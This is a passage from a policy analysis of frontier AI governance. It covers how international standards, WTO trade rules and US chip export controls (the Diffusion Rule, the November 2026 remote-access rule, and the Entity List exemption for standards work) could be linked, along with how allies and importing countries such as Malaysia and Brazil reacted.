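Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make some of this compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these elements is an international standard, but a regulator would need agreed measurements to decide what counts as "much stronger".

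| Measure | Legal force | External standard for developers | Who sets the detailed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | None yet; developers can use the code of practice | The code's drafters, or a company that can defend its own methods |
| California | Binding | Mentions standards in general | The company |
| New York | Binding from January 2027 | Follows California's approach | The company |
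| Illinois | Binding; audits from 2028 | Mentions standards in general; auditors must follow accepted auditing standards | The company |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None | The company |
| Amodei's proposal | None unless Congress acts | None among its five elements | Congress and a regulator |

### What trade rules add

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade can encourage governments to use the same standard. A government that writes a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim such as safety. If the regulation follows such a standard, the WTO presumes it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise.

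Peru won a WTO case against the EU in 2002 over the name "sardines". The EU allowed companies to use the name for only one species, common in European waters, while an international food standard allowed it for other species with a suitable label. The Appellate Body found that WTO rules required the EU to base its regulation on the standard. If ISO published a method for testing frontier models and the EU required a very different one, another country could make a similar complaint. The rules do not oblige any government to regulate AI.

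In 2000 a WTO committee agreed on six principles for developing international standards. They give no organisation a monopoly, but an ISO standard meets them more easily than a specification written by a few AI laboratories.

| Principle | ISO standard | Specification from a few laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | National bodies can see and comment on drafts | The laboratories would have to publish drafts and invite comments, not just release the final text |
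| Openness | National bodies from all WTO members can take part | Fails if members need an invitation |
| Impartiality and consensus | Each country has one vote, though rich countries and large companies have more influence | The authors regulate themselves and perhaps their competitors |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Relevant to many industries, but may be out of date for frontier models | Probably its greatest strength, since the authors build the models |
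| Coherence | ISO coordinates its work with IEC and ITU | May duplicate or contradict SC 42's work |
| Development dimension | ISO helps poorer countries take part, with limited success | Poorer countries have no role unless the laboratories give them one |

Whether a standard counts as international can depend on how open the body behind it is to new members. In 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement was not an international standard, because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation. A specification from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably fail for the same reason, even if it were better than anything ISO had published. The companies could solve this by submitting their text to ISO, where every member could vote on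 it.

It is less clear how much of AI regulation the agreement covers. It applies to goods and the ways companies make them. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, for which the WTO has weaker rules on standards. A duty to publish a safety framework also has little to do with a product's characteristics. The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021, which suggests it thought the agreement might cover at least part of the law.

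### National security exceptions

Trade rules constrain governments least on the most dangerous uses of AI. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lists national security among the legitimate aims of regulation, so a government can reject an international standard that would not protect its security well enough, though it might still have to defend that decision.

The WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), gives governments more freedom. In certain circumstances, including an "emergency in international relations", they can take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests. They can also withhold information whose disclosure would harm those interests. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that panels may review whether such an emergency exists. The United States rejects that view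 and has invoked national security in response to China's WTO complaint about US chip controls. Lawyers disagree about whether the GATT exception applies to the agreement on technical barriers.

Even a country that won its case might get little from it. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments, so a government that loses before a panel can often stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. Trade rules may therefore encourage countries to share a format for incident reports, but they are unlikely to make one country accept another's test for biological weapons.

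### One model, one set of tests, three jurisdictions

Mutual recognition reduces repeated testing without requiring identical laws. If the EU, South Korea and Illinois agreed to accept results from accredited laboratories that use a common standard, an American developer offering a model in all three would have to repeat fewer tests. No such agreement exists yet for frontier AI.

A laboratory in California gives the model 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The model solves 60 with its safeguards off and 5 with them on. The laboratory reports the test conditions in about as much detail as OpenAI recommends for third-party evaluations.

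| | EU | South Korea | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that carry over | Both scores and the test conditions | The same | The same, as evidence for the auditor |
| Extra evidence | Tests for the code's other risks, such as harmful manipulation | Tests of the safeguards in Korean | Records showing whether the developer followed its own framework |
| Remaining decision | Whether the AI Office accepts the developer's case that the risk is acceptable | Whether the ministry in charge considers the safety measures adequate under Korea's AI law | Whether the auditor finds that the developer complied with the state law |
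| If the answer is no | The Commission can impose fines or restrict the model | The ministry can order changes | The state can seek penalties |

If the common tests take eight weeks of laboratory time and the EU and Korean additions take a week each, recognition reduces the total from 26 weeks to 10. Recognition also limits how many people need access to an unreleased model and to secret questions about hacking.

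The three governments can still reach different decisions. The EU might accept a score of five, while South Korea might worry that someone who stole the weights could switch off the safeguards and get the full 60. Similarly, American and European drug regulators accept many of each other's factory inspections, but each decides for itself which drugs to approve.

The agreement would need a rule on when results expire, because a score may no longer hold after the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. It would also need a check on lenient laboratories. South Korea could repeat 20 of the tasks, chosen at random, with the safeguards off. If the laboratory had reported only 20 successes instead of 60, South Korea's results would differ on about eight tasks, which would be hard to attribute to chance. If it had reported 50, they would differ on only about two, which might be chance.

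Illinois is the hardest of the three to include. Its law has a procedure for recognising federal requirements at least as strict as its own, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, but none for recognising foreign ones. A federal law could give the EU and South Korea a single American regulator to deal with. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that such a law require at least one qualified independent evaluator and override state laws only on the safety functions it covers. Congress would then have to decide whether an evaluator accredited in the EU or South Korea counts as qualified.

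## Can export licences be tied to standards?

Export licences can help enforce a standard in a country whose laws do not require it. If a data centre in Malaysia cannot buy Nvidia's chips without meeting a security standard, it has a strong reason to meet it. The United States issued worldwide rules of this kind in January 2025 but dropped them two days before most companies had to comply. Under its current rules, licensing depends mainly on where the buyer is headquartered and on officials' case-by-case decisions.

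### How a standard becomes a licence condition

BIS could make a certificate that the buyer meets the standard one of the conditions it attaches to a licence. In a mild version, BIS would count the certificate in the buyer's favour when reviewing an application, and in a stricter one it would refuse any application without it. Buyers would gain most from pre-approval, which would let a company that meets the standard receive chips without a new licence for each order. BIS has pre-approved some foreign companies as "validated end users" since 2007.

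Suppose a Malaysian company wants 20,000 chips, worth about $600 million at $30,000 each. A licence tied to a standard could work like this:

1. BIS announces which edition of the standard it accepts and which certifiers it trusts.
2. The company hires one of them to inspect its site, its security and its checks on customers.
3. The exporter sends the certificate to BIS with its application.
4. BIS looks into matters that a certifier cannot, such as intelligence about the company's owners.
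5. If BIS approves the sale, the company reports regularly on where the chips are and who uses them, and the certifier comes back to check.

BIS cannot easily recover chips after delivery, so its main threat is to refuse a licence for the next order. This works best against companies that expect to keep buying, as most AI data centre operators do.

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) already includes one outside check. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a US measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP but faster memory. BIS seems to have set the limit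 to fit existing products, since AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900.

An independent laboratory in the United States has to test these chips before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The exporter must also certify that there are enough chips for American customers, as Baker McKenzie explains. If an exporter meets all the conditions, BIS reviews its application case by case, when it would otherwise be expected to refuse. This improves the exporter's chances but does not guarantee a licence. The laboratory examines the chip, not the buyer, so the test cannot show how safely anyone will use it.

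### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration went much further in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere but made exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. The rule offered large numbers of chips to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

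| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Almost unlimited for companies headquartered there |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | BIS would normally refuse |

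Buyers in the middle group could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of their country's allowance. A government could double the allowance by signing a technology security agreement with the US government.

Companies that met the rule's security standards could exceed the caps by becoming trusted buyers. A company headquartered in a middle-group country could eventually install the equivalent of 320,000 H100s there, more than six times the ordinary cap. A company from the United States or an allied country could build across most of the world under a single authorisation, but had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the trusted group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million chips would therefore have needed at least 500,000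 in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 in India.

The security requirements relied on existing American standards. For cybersecurity, the main one was FedRAMP High, a set of about 400 controls for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. Independent assessors already check companies against it. The rule also covered physical security, staff and suppliers. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the baseline security obligations would have applied from January 2026, eight months after most of the rule.

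These standards aimed to protect chips and model weights. A developer could have trained a dangerous model in a data centre that met every one of them, because access to chips did not depend on how well anyone tested models. The rule was still the fullest attempt so far to reward buyers for meeting a published standard.

### Why the rule never took effect

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US partners.

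Most of the anger was about the country groups and caps. Poland and Germany are both EU and NATO members, but a Polish company with excellent security would have faced limits that a German company with poor security would not. Buyers had less reason to object to the security standards, although small companies would have found FedRAMP High expensive. No company ever bought chips under the trusted buyer system, so it provides little evidence about whether certificates would have kept chips away from smugglers.

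The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused further confusion. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that a 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operated (Wise, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). In November 2026 BIS formally removed the worldwide licence requirement, the classification for model weights and several licence exceptions, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing.

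### The American AI Exports Program and the Gulf deals

President Trump replaced the Diffusion Rule's approach with one that promotes exports. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers: chips and data centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The Commerce Department chooses priority packages, which can receive federal support such as loans and loan guarantees. In October 2025 the department asked the public how to run the programme.

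Every package must include measures to secure its models and systems, but the order does not name a standard for them. Selected packages still need any required export licences. The programme could still be a convenient place to introduce a standard, because the government could ask for certified security in return for something companies want.

In the Gulf, the United States has negotiated security terms deal by deal. The United Arab Emirates agreed in May 2025 to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. It also promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It said both had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not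 cite a public standard.

At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each authorisation comes to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country without trusted buyers. The private terms may be stricter than FedRAMP High, but a company in Kenya or Brazil cannot read them to find out how to get the same treatment, and it probably could not match the Emirati investment.

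### The rule of 19 November 2026

For years Chinese companies rented access to chips abroad that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now closes much of that gap.

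The rule first requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to an overseas data centre that they know will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still counts. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and an exporter cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. BIS will review applications case by case.

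The licence requirement continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips from somebody else. The requirement also covers chips inside foreign-made servers.

A second requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Until November, exporters could send chips to most buyers in the five countries without a licence, so BIS could not attach licence conditions to those exports.

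Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the second requirement if BIS receives monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The remote access requirement instead exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shoppers and social media users see. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security.

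The rule also affects chip factories and packaging companies. They must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the designer can show otherwise, and designers in countries that need a licence have fewer ways to do so. BIS says it may also punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

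| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the text |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for certain shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold need a licence to continue |

According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the Commerce Department used a 2018 law to skip the usual consultation, so comments come after the rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the bureau was not its main author.

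Chips that stay in the United States remain a gap in export controls. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, since 12,000,000 divided by 15,800 is 759.5. It takes far fewer of the newer chips.

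| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |
| GB300 (each processor) | About 60,000 | About 200 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 processors, so two racks are under the threshold and a third goes over it. A single rack of its later Rubin chips comes to about 10 million or 14 million TPP, depending on which of Nvidia's published speeds counts, so a data centre could exceed the threshold with its first rack.

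A threshold of 760 H100s is lower than it needs to be to stop frontier training. The model in the earlier example, just below California's limit, needed 50,000 chips for 56 days. The same run would take about ten years on 760 chips. The threshold is also low enough to restrict smaller training runs. At the same speed per chip, 760 H100s could repeat the training of BLOOM, the open model from 2022, in about three weeks.

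A low threshold also makes it harder to split a large project between sites. A Chinese developer that wanted 50,000 H100s would need at least 66 data centres, each below the limit. BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single system, which describes most arrangements useful for training. The limit would become easier to evade if developers learned to train well across sites that exchange data only occasionally.

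TPP measures the speed of chips and does not account for how long a customer uses them. Someone who rents 700 H100s for a year gets six times as much computing as someone who rents 1,400 for a month, but only the second is above 12,000,000 TPP. A rule that counted operations over a year would be closer to what matters for training, but it would need better records from the data centre.

### Where a standard could reduce discretion

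According to BIS's summary, the November rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, but the summary names no outside standard for doing so. Two careful exporters could disagree about the same customer. If a Chinese company owned 49 percent of a Singapore start-up and could appoint its chief executive, one exporter might treat the start-up as Singaporean because its registered headquarters is there, while another might decide that the Chinese shareholder controls it.

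| Question for BIS or the exporter | What a standard could settle | What officials would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does the customer get? | How to count shared chips, short rentals and linked sites | Where to put the threshold |
| Who controls the customer? | Which ownership records to check, and how often | What to do about a link that only intelligence reveals |
| Is the customer running a recommender system? | Which records the customer must keep | Whether the exemption is worth the risk |
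| Is the data centre secure? | Tests against a particular kind of attacker | How much security a sale requires |
| Does a country tolerate evasion? | How to count missing chips and investigations | Whether to punish the country |

Counting and customer checks are the easiest to standardise. Cloud companies already keep billing records, and banks have decades of experience identifying who owns their customers. The recommender exemption is harder to standardise, because the same chips can rank advertisements and train a language model on the same day, and a customer may disguise the training.

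Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects for public comments. A company could propose a counting method in its comment, and BIS could adopt it in the final rule without giving up any power to refuse a licence. BIS could later replace that method with an international one.

Published criteria would also make it easier to see when officials fail to act. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and delayed for months a decision to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The department listed it on 23 November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. A standard could not have made officials pursue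 the case, but if Megaspeed had needed a certificate every year to keep buying, BIS would have had to accept a failed audit openly or stop the sales.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The US government has also used export controls on AI models, with even less published guidance. A Commerce Department order on 12 June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. An executive order in June had asked for a voluntary system of early government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

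It is unclear how export law should apply to a model that stays on its developer's servers. BIS had long held that nothing was exported when a foreign customer used software on an American server but could not download it. The November rule narrows that position for computing power. It also removes the classification for model weights, which was the most obvious legal basis for controlling models. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022.

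Anthropic had no public standard to consult before it released the models. A standard could have named the dangerous capabilities to test for, the results that would justify a withdrawal, and the evidence the company needed to have it reversed. Its competitors could have used the same document to avoid a similar order. Foreign customers would have had some idea whether the interruption would last days or months.

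The government might reply that it sometimes has to act on a new danger before anyone can write a test for it, or on intelligence it cannot publish. It could still publish the procedure for such cases. For example, the procedure could require officials to tell the company within two days which capability concerns them, let an independent tester with a security clearance examine the model, and reach a decision within two weeks. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a model, but the June order shows that another part of the Commerce Department can. A CAISI test could therefore help developers even without legal force.

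### Belfield's proposal for chips in return for common rules

In 2024, Haydn Belfield proposed tying sales of advanced chips to common rules. Countries would regulate their own frontier developers, and an International AI Agency would check whether each country's system met common requirements. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the supplying countries would sell advanced chips only to countries whose systems the agency had certified.

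Belfield models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would reward countries for overseeing their developers, whereas the Diffusion Rule rewarded companies for protecting their data centres. A secure data centre would therefore not be enough if the host country let a developer train a dangerous model inside it. The exporting countries would also share the export decision with an international agency, so a buyer would depend less on US politics.

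Tying export licences to standards is more practical for chips than for most goods, because the chip supply chain depends on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Their governments could enforce an agreement to do this if they all applied it. However, a government that stopped applying it could win a lot of business, and China will have less need for the agreement as its own factories improve.

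The United States might not currently qualify, because it has no federal law on frontier safety and its state laws mostly let companies write their own rules. If it exempted itself as the main supplier, other countries could fairly say the agreement controlled everyone except the developers most likely to cause a disaster. If it accepted the rules, it would have to let an international agency judge American law, which Congress would probably resist.

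Certifying a whole country is also imprecise. A country may have a good law but too few inspectors, or one reckless company among many careful ones. Cutting off its entire chip supply would hurt hospitals and universities as well as the offender. The agency could reduce this problem by certifying large data centres separately and exempting small orders, as the Diffusion Rule did.

The United States could try a smaller version without a treaty, by offering simpler licences to countries whose AI safety institutes can run agreed tests and examine models trained on their territory. Singapore would be an obvious candidate, since it belongs to the international network of institutes and is leading work on an ISO/IEC test specification. Under the November rule, it gets no credit for this work and needs licences on the same terms as the other four countries.

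### Predictability, inspection and coercion

A published licence condition lets a company find out what it needs before it spends money on a building. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, in the weeks after the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. An operator with only local customers could have used a recognised certificate to reassure its bank and get a faster answer from BIS.

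The benefit depends on the government keeping its commitments. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the next administration abandoned it. Samsung and SK Hynix had pre-approval to receive American equipment at their chip plants in China, but in August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw that approval. A buyer would trust a certificate more if BIS promised to honour it for a fixed period unless the buyer broke the conditions.

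More predictable trade may also mean more trade than the controls were meant to allow. Rhodium Group estimates that if Chinese companies could rent chips through large American cloud providers, the United States would have seven times as much compute as Chinese companies could use in 2027, but only three to five times as much by 2030. With strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales, it would have 12 times as much in 2027 and 5 to 17 times as much in 2030, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself. A standard could help an American cloud provider prove that a Chinese customer followed the rules, but the US government would still have to decide whether to allow sales of computing power to that customer at all.

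Box-ticking is a bigger danger for export licences than for ordinary certificates. A certificate that helps a company buy $600 million of chips is worth far more than one that reassures its customers, so the company has more reason to hide problems. The company also pays the certifier. BIS could choose the certifier and charge the company for the work. It could also bar certifiers that miss a large diversion of chips.

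Inspectors would have a lot to look for, since SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Some of its evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Most of the gap probably arises because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first sends them, so the gap includes equipment that passes through countries such as Malaysia. The category also includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI systems. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

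SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, and prices alone cannot show how many of the servers were illegal. Even so, a certifier who visits once a year would be unlikely to stop trade on this scale. Licences would need to require surprise inspections or technical location checks, and BIS would have to act on the results. Without these, written conditions could make enforcement harder, because an exporter could cite a valid certificate as proof that it had no reason to suspect the buyer.

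Tying export licences to a standard risks coercing importing countries, because a voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice when the only major supplier of a product demands it. The buyer's government may have voted against the standard or never had a chance to vote. The US government can also add new demands once a country has built its data centres around American chips. Using an ISO or IEC standard would give importers a say in the text, but not in how BIS applies it.

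The November rule is also hard to defend as a neutral security measure. In Johor, a Malaysian operator needs a licence for its chips, while an American company only has to file monthly reports, even if its security is worse. BIS could offer the same exemption to any company that passes a common audit and accepts inspections. It could also require American companies in the five countries to pass the audit. American companies would lose an advantage over local competitors, but BIS would learn more about the American companies' data centres than it can from monthly reports.

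## Do export controls make international standards harder to agree?

Export controls have disrupted standards work at least once. After BIS restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American companies held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and BIS took five years to write an exemption that dealt with most of the problem. The effect on governments is harder to see. The United States and China kept talking about AI in 2026 while the chip rules tightened, though they agreed on little. Chip-importing countries have complained mostly about trade rather than standards.

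### American engineers and Huawei

Under US rules, a company exports technology when it reveals that technology to a foreign person, even in a meeting room in California. In May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on its Entity List, so American engineers needed a licence to share any covered technology with it. Huawei kept taking part in many of the standards organisations that American companies also used. Published information was exempt, but draft standards and technical comments are often not public.

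BIS changed the rules four times:

- May 2019: a temporary licence allowed American companies to work on 5G standards alongside Huawei.
- June 2020: under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), companies could share low-level technology with Huawei and 114 of its affiliates, but only in recognised standards organisations.
- September 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the exemption to other companies on the Entity List and to some software, including certain encryption.
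- July 2024: BIS took qualifying standards work outside the export rules altogether.

The early versions failed partly because engineers could not tell whether other participants worked for listed companies. Standards bodies usually record which country a proposal comes from but not which company each participant works for, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024). An exemption for Huawei therefore did not help an American who might also be talking to another listed company. The 2022 version covered only companies listed under one section of the rules, and BIS had listed more than 400 others under different sections since June 2020. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

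By 2024 BIS had concluded that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had come to see the United States as a poor place to meet. It decided that losing influence over standards was a greater threat to national security than letting listed companies see low-level technology.

This account relies heavily on comments from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules, and BIS did not count missed meetings or lost proposals. The law firm Gesmer thought the 2022 rule gave it and other commenters virtually everything they had asked for, but six commenters told BIS that it still hindered American participation. Still, BIS had little reason to exaggerate the damage its own rules had done. The damage was mostly to American influence, because Huawei could keep making proposals while its competitors consulted their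 lawyers.

### What companies can share now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity* sets two tests for the exemption. First, the technology or software must be absent from the Commerce Control List, be on it only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belong to one of a few named categories, such as certain encryption and spacecraft technology. Second, somebody must have published the standard or intend to publish it. The exemption covers sharing while a committee writes the standard and afterwards, when companies apply it or test whether a product conforms.

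This matters for frontier AI because several Chinese AI organisations are now on the Entity List. In 2025 BIS added Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI's models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The regulation does not mention AI testing, so the table applies its general wording to some likely cases.

| What an American company might share | Likely position under the exemption |
|---|---|
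| Definitions of incidents and severity levels | Allowed, as they contain little or no controlled technology |
| Rules for running and reporting a test | Usually allowed |
| Hacking tasks | Depends on the task, as the control list includes some technology for developing intrusion software |
| Questions whose answers explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen | Not allowed if the content is on the control list |
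| Encryption that protects model weights | Allowed for the categories the regulation names |
| Design details of a controlled AI chip, for instance to improve location checks | Not allowed |
| Model weights, or access to an unreleased model | Unclear |

Secret test questions do not automatically fail the second test, which concerns publication of the standard, not of everything companies share while applying it. An American laboratory could therefore give a listed Chinese company a secret set of ordinary programming tasks under a published test method, but not detailed questions about nerve agents.

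Model weights are the most confusing case. They no longer have their own classification, so they might pass the first test. However, the June order against Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could receive the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order also treated network access as a controlled release, contrary to BIS's earlier advice. By that reasoning, an American developer might need a licence to let a tester in Singapore send questions to its model. It is unclear whether the standards exemption would override such an order.

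Lawyers will remember the order, even though it was brief. BIS could avoid another Huawei episode by publishing guidance on AI testing before the main committees start work. The guidance could list what companies may share without approval and give them a quick way to get approval for the rest.

### How importing countries and allies reacted

When the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the tiered Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it said the rule would give international partners greater clarity. Many of those partners were unhappy with the rule, which put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the tier with limits on chip purchases. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

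A later BIS draft, leaked in March 2026, caused similar worries. It would have required foreign buyers to get prior approval for more than about 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. For more than 200,000, it would have required the buyer to invest in American AI and the buyer's government to give security assurances. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese academic commentary, warned that inspections by US officials could turn foreign data centres into American enclaves. It also quoted Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden, who feared that the administration was more interested in leverage over allies than in security. BIS withdrew the draft within about a week.

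The November 2026 licence requirement for five countries drew both compliance and complaints. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari also planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had formally explained the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). He wanted to know how the rule applied to services that data centres provide to third parties.

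On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules without knowing who was importing the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked Washington for the companies' names. The request is reasonable because BIS has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion. An agreed format for sharing chip records would give Malaysia something it wants and make it easier for BIS to tell whether a country is failing to enforce the rules because it lacks information or because it isn't trying.

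Brazil's government said it was assessing the effects of the US chip restrictions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule gives no reason for listing Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, plans to use a large data centre. *Governo Trump impõe restrições tecnológicas e comerciais ao Brasil* (Galão, 2026) describes how the restrictions also came amid American pressure on Brazilian farm exports. A government that sees chip licences as part of a trade dispute is less likely to accept them as a neutral security measure.

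Resentment could spread to standards committees, but it would have little effect on votes. Even if the five countries and China were all voting members of SC 42 and voted together, they would have only six of the 11 votes needed to block a draft when 40 members vote. The more likely problem is that officials in these countries would suspect that any American proposal on data centre security or chip tracking would become the next licence condition.

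### Which allies could match the controls

Most allies would find it legally easier to agree on a standard than to copy American export controls. A 2025 CSIS study compared the main allies' powers with those of the United States and China.

| Government | Adding items to its control list | Restricting named companies | Restricting particular uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU countries | Yes, for public security or human rights | Only through sanctions | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
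| Japan | Yes | Yes, for links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Yes | Yes, but less broadly than the United States | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| China | Yes, and it can apply the controls to goods abroad | Yes, since 2024 | Any use likely to endanger its security or interests |

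In 2023, the Netherlands used its national powers to require export licences for some chipmaking machines, and Japan used a 1949 law to do the same for 23 types of equipment. But both countries announced the controls months before they took effect. Chinese companies bought $5 billion of chipmaking equipment from abroad in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

Allies could also attach a common safety standard to their own licences. This would have the most effect in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. But allies have no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, so companies can avoid their controls by moving production abroad. When Japan restricted exports of certain chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

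A common control list would be harder to agree than a standard. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main agreement on exports with both civilian and military uses, can take three years to add an item, about as long as a slow ISO project. Russia is a member and can block additions. Allies that match American controls also risk retaliation. In 2022 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that closer alignment with the US would have consequences. Adopting an ISO test method is unlikely to provoke the same response, especially if China voted for it.

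### China's objections and its own standards

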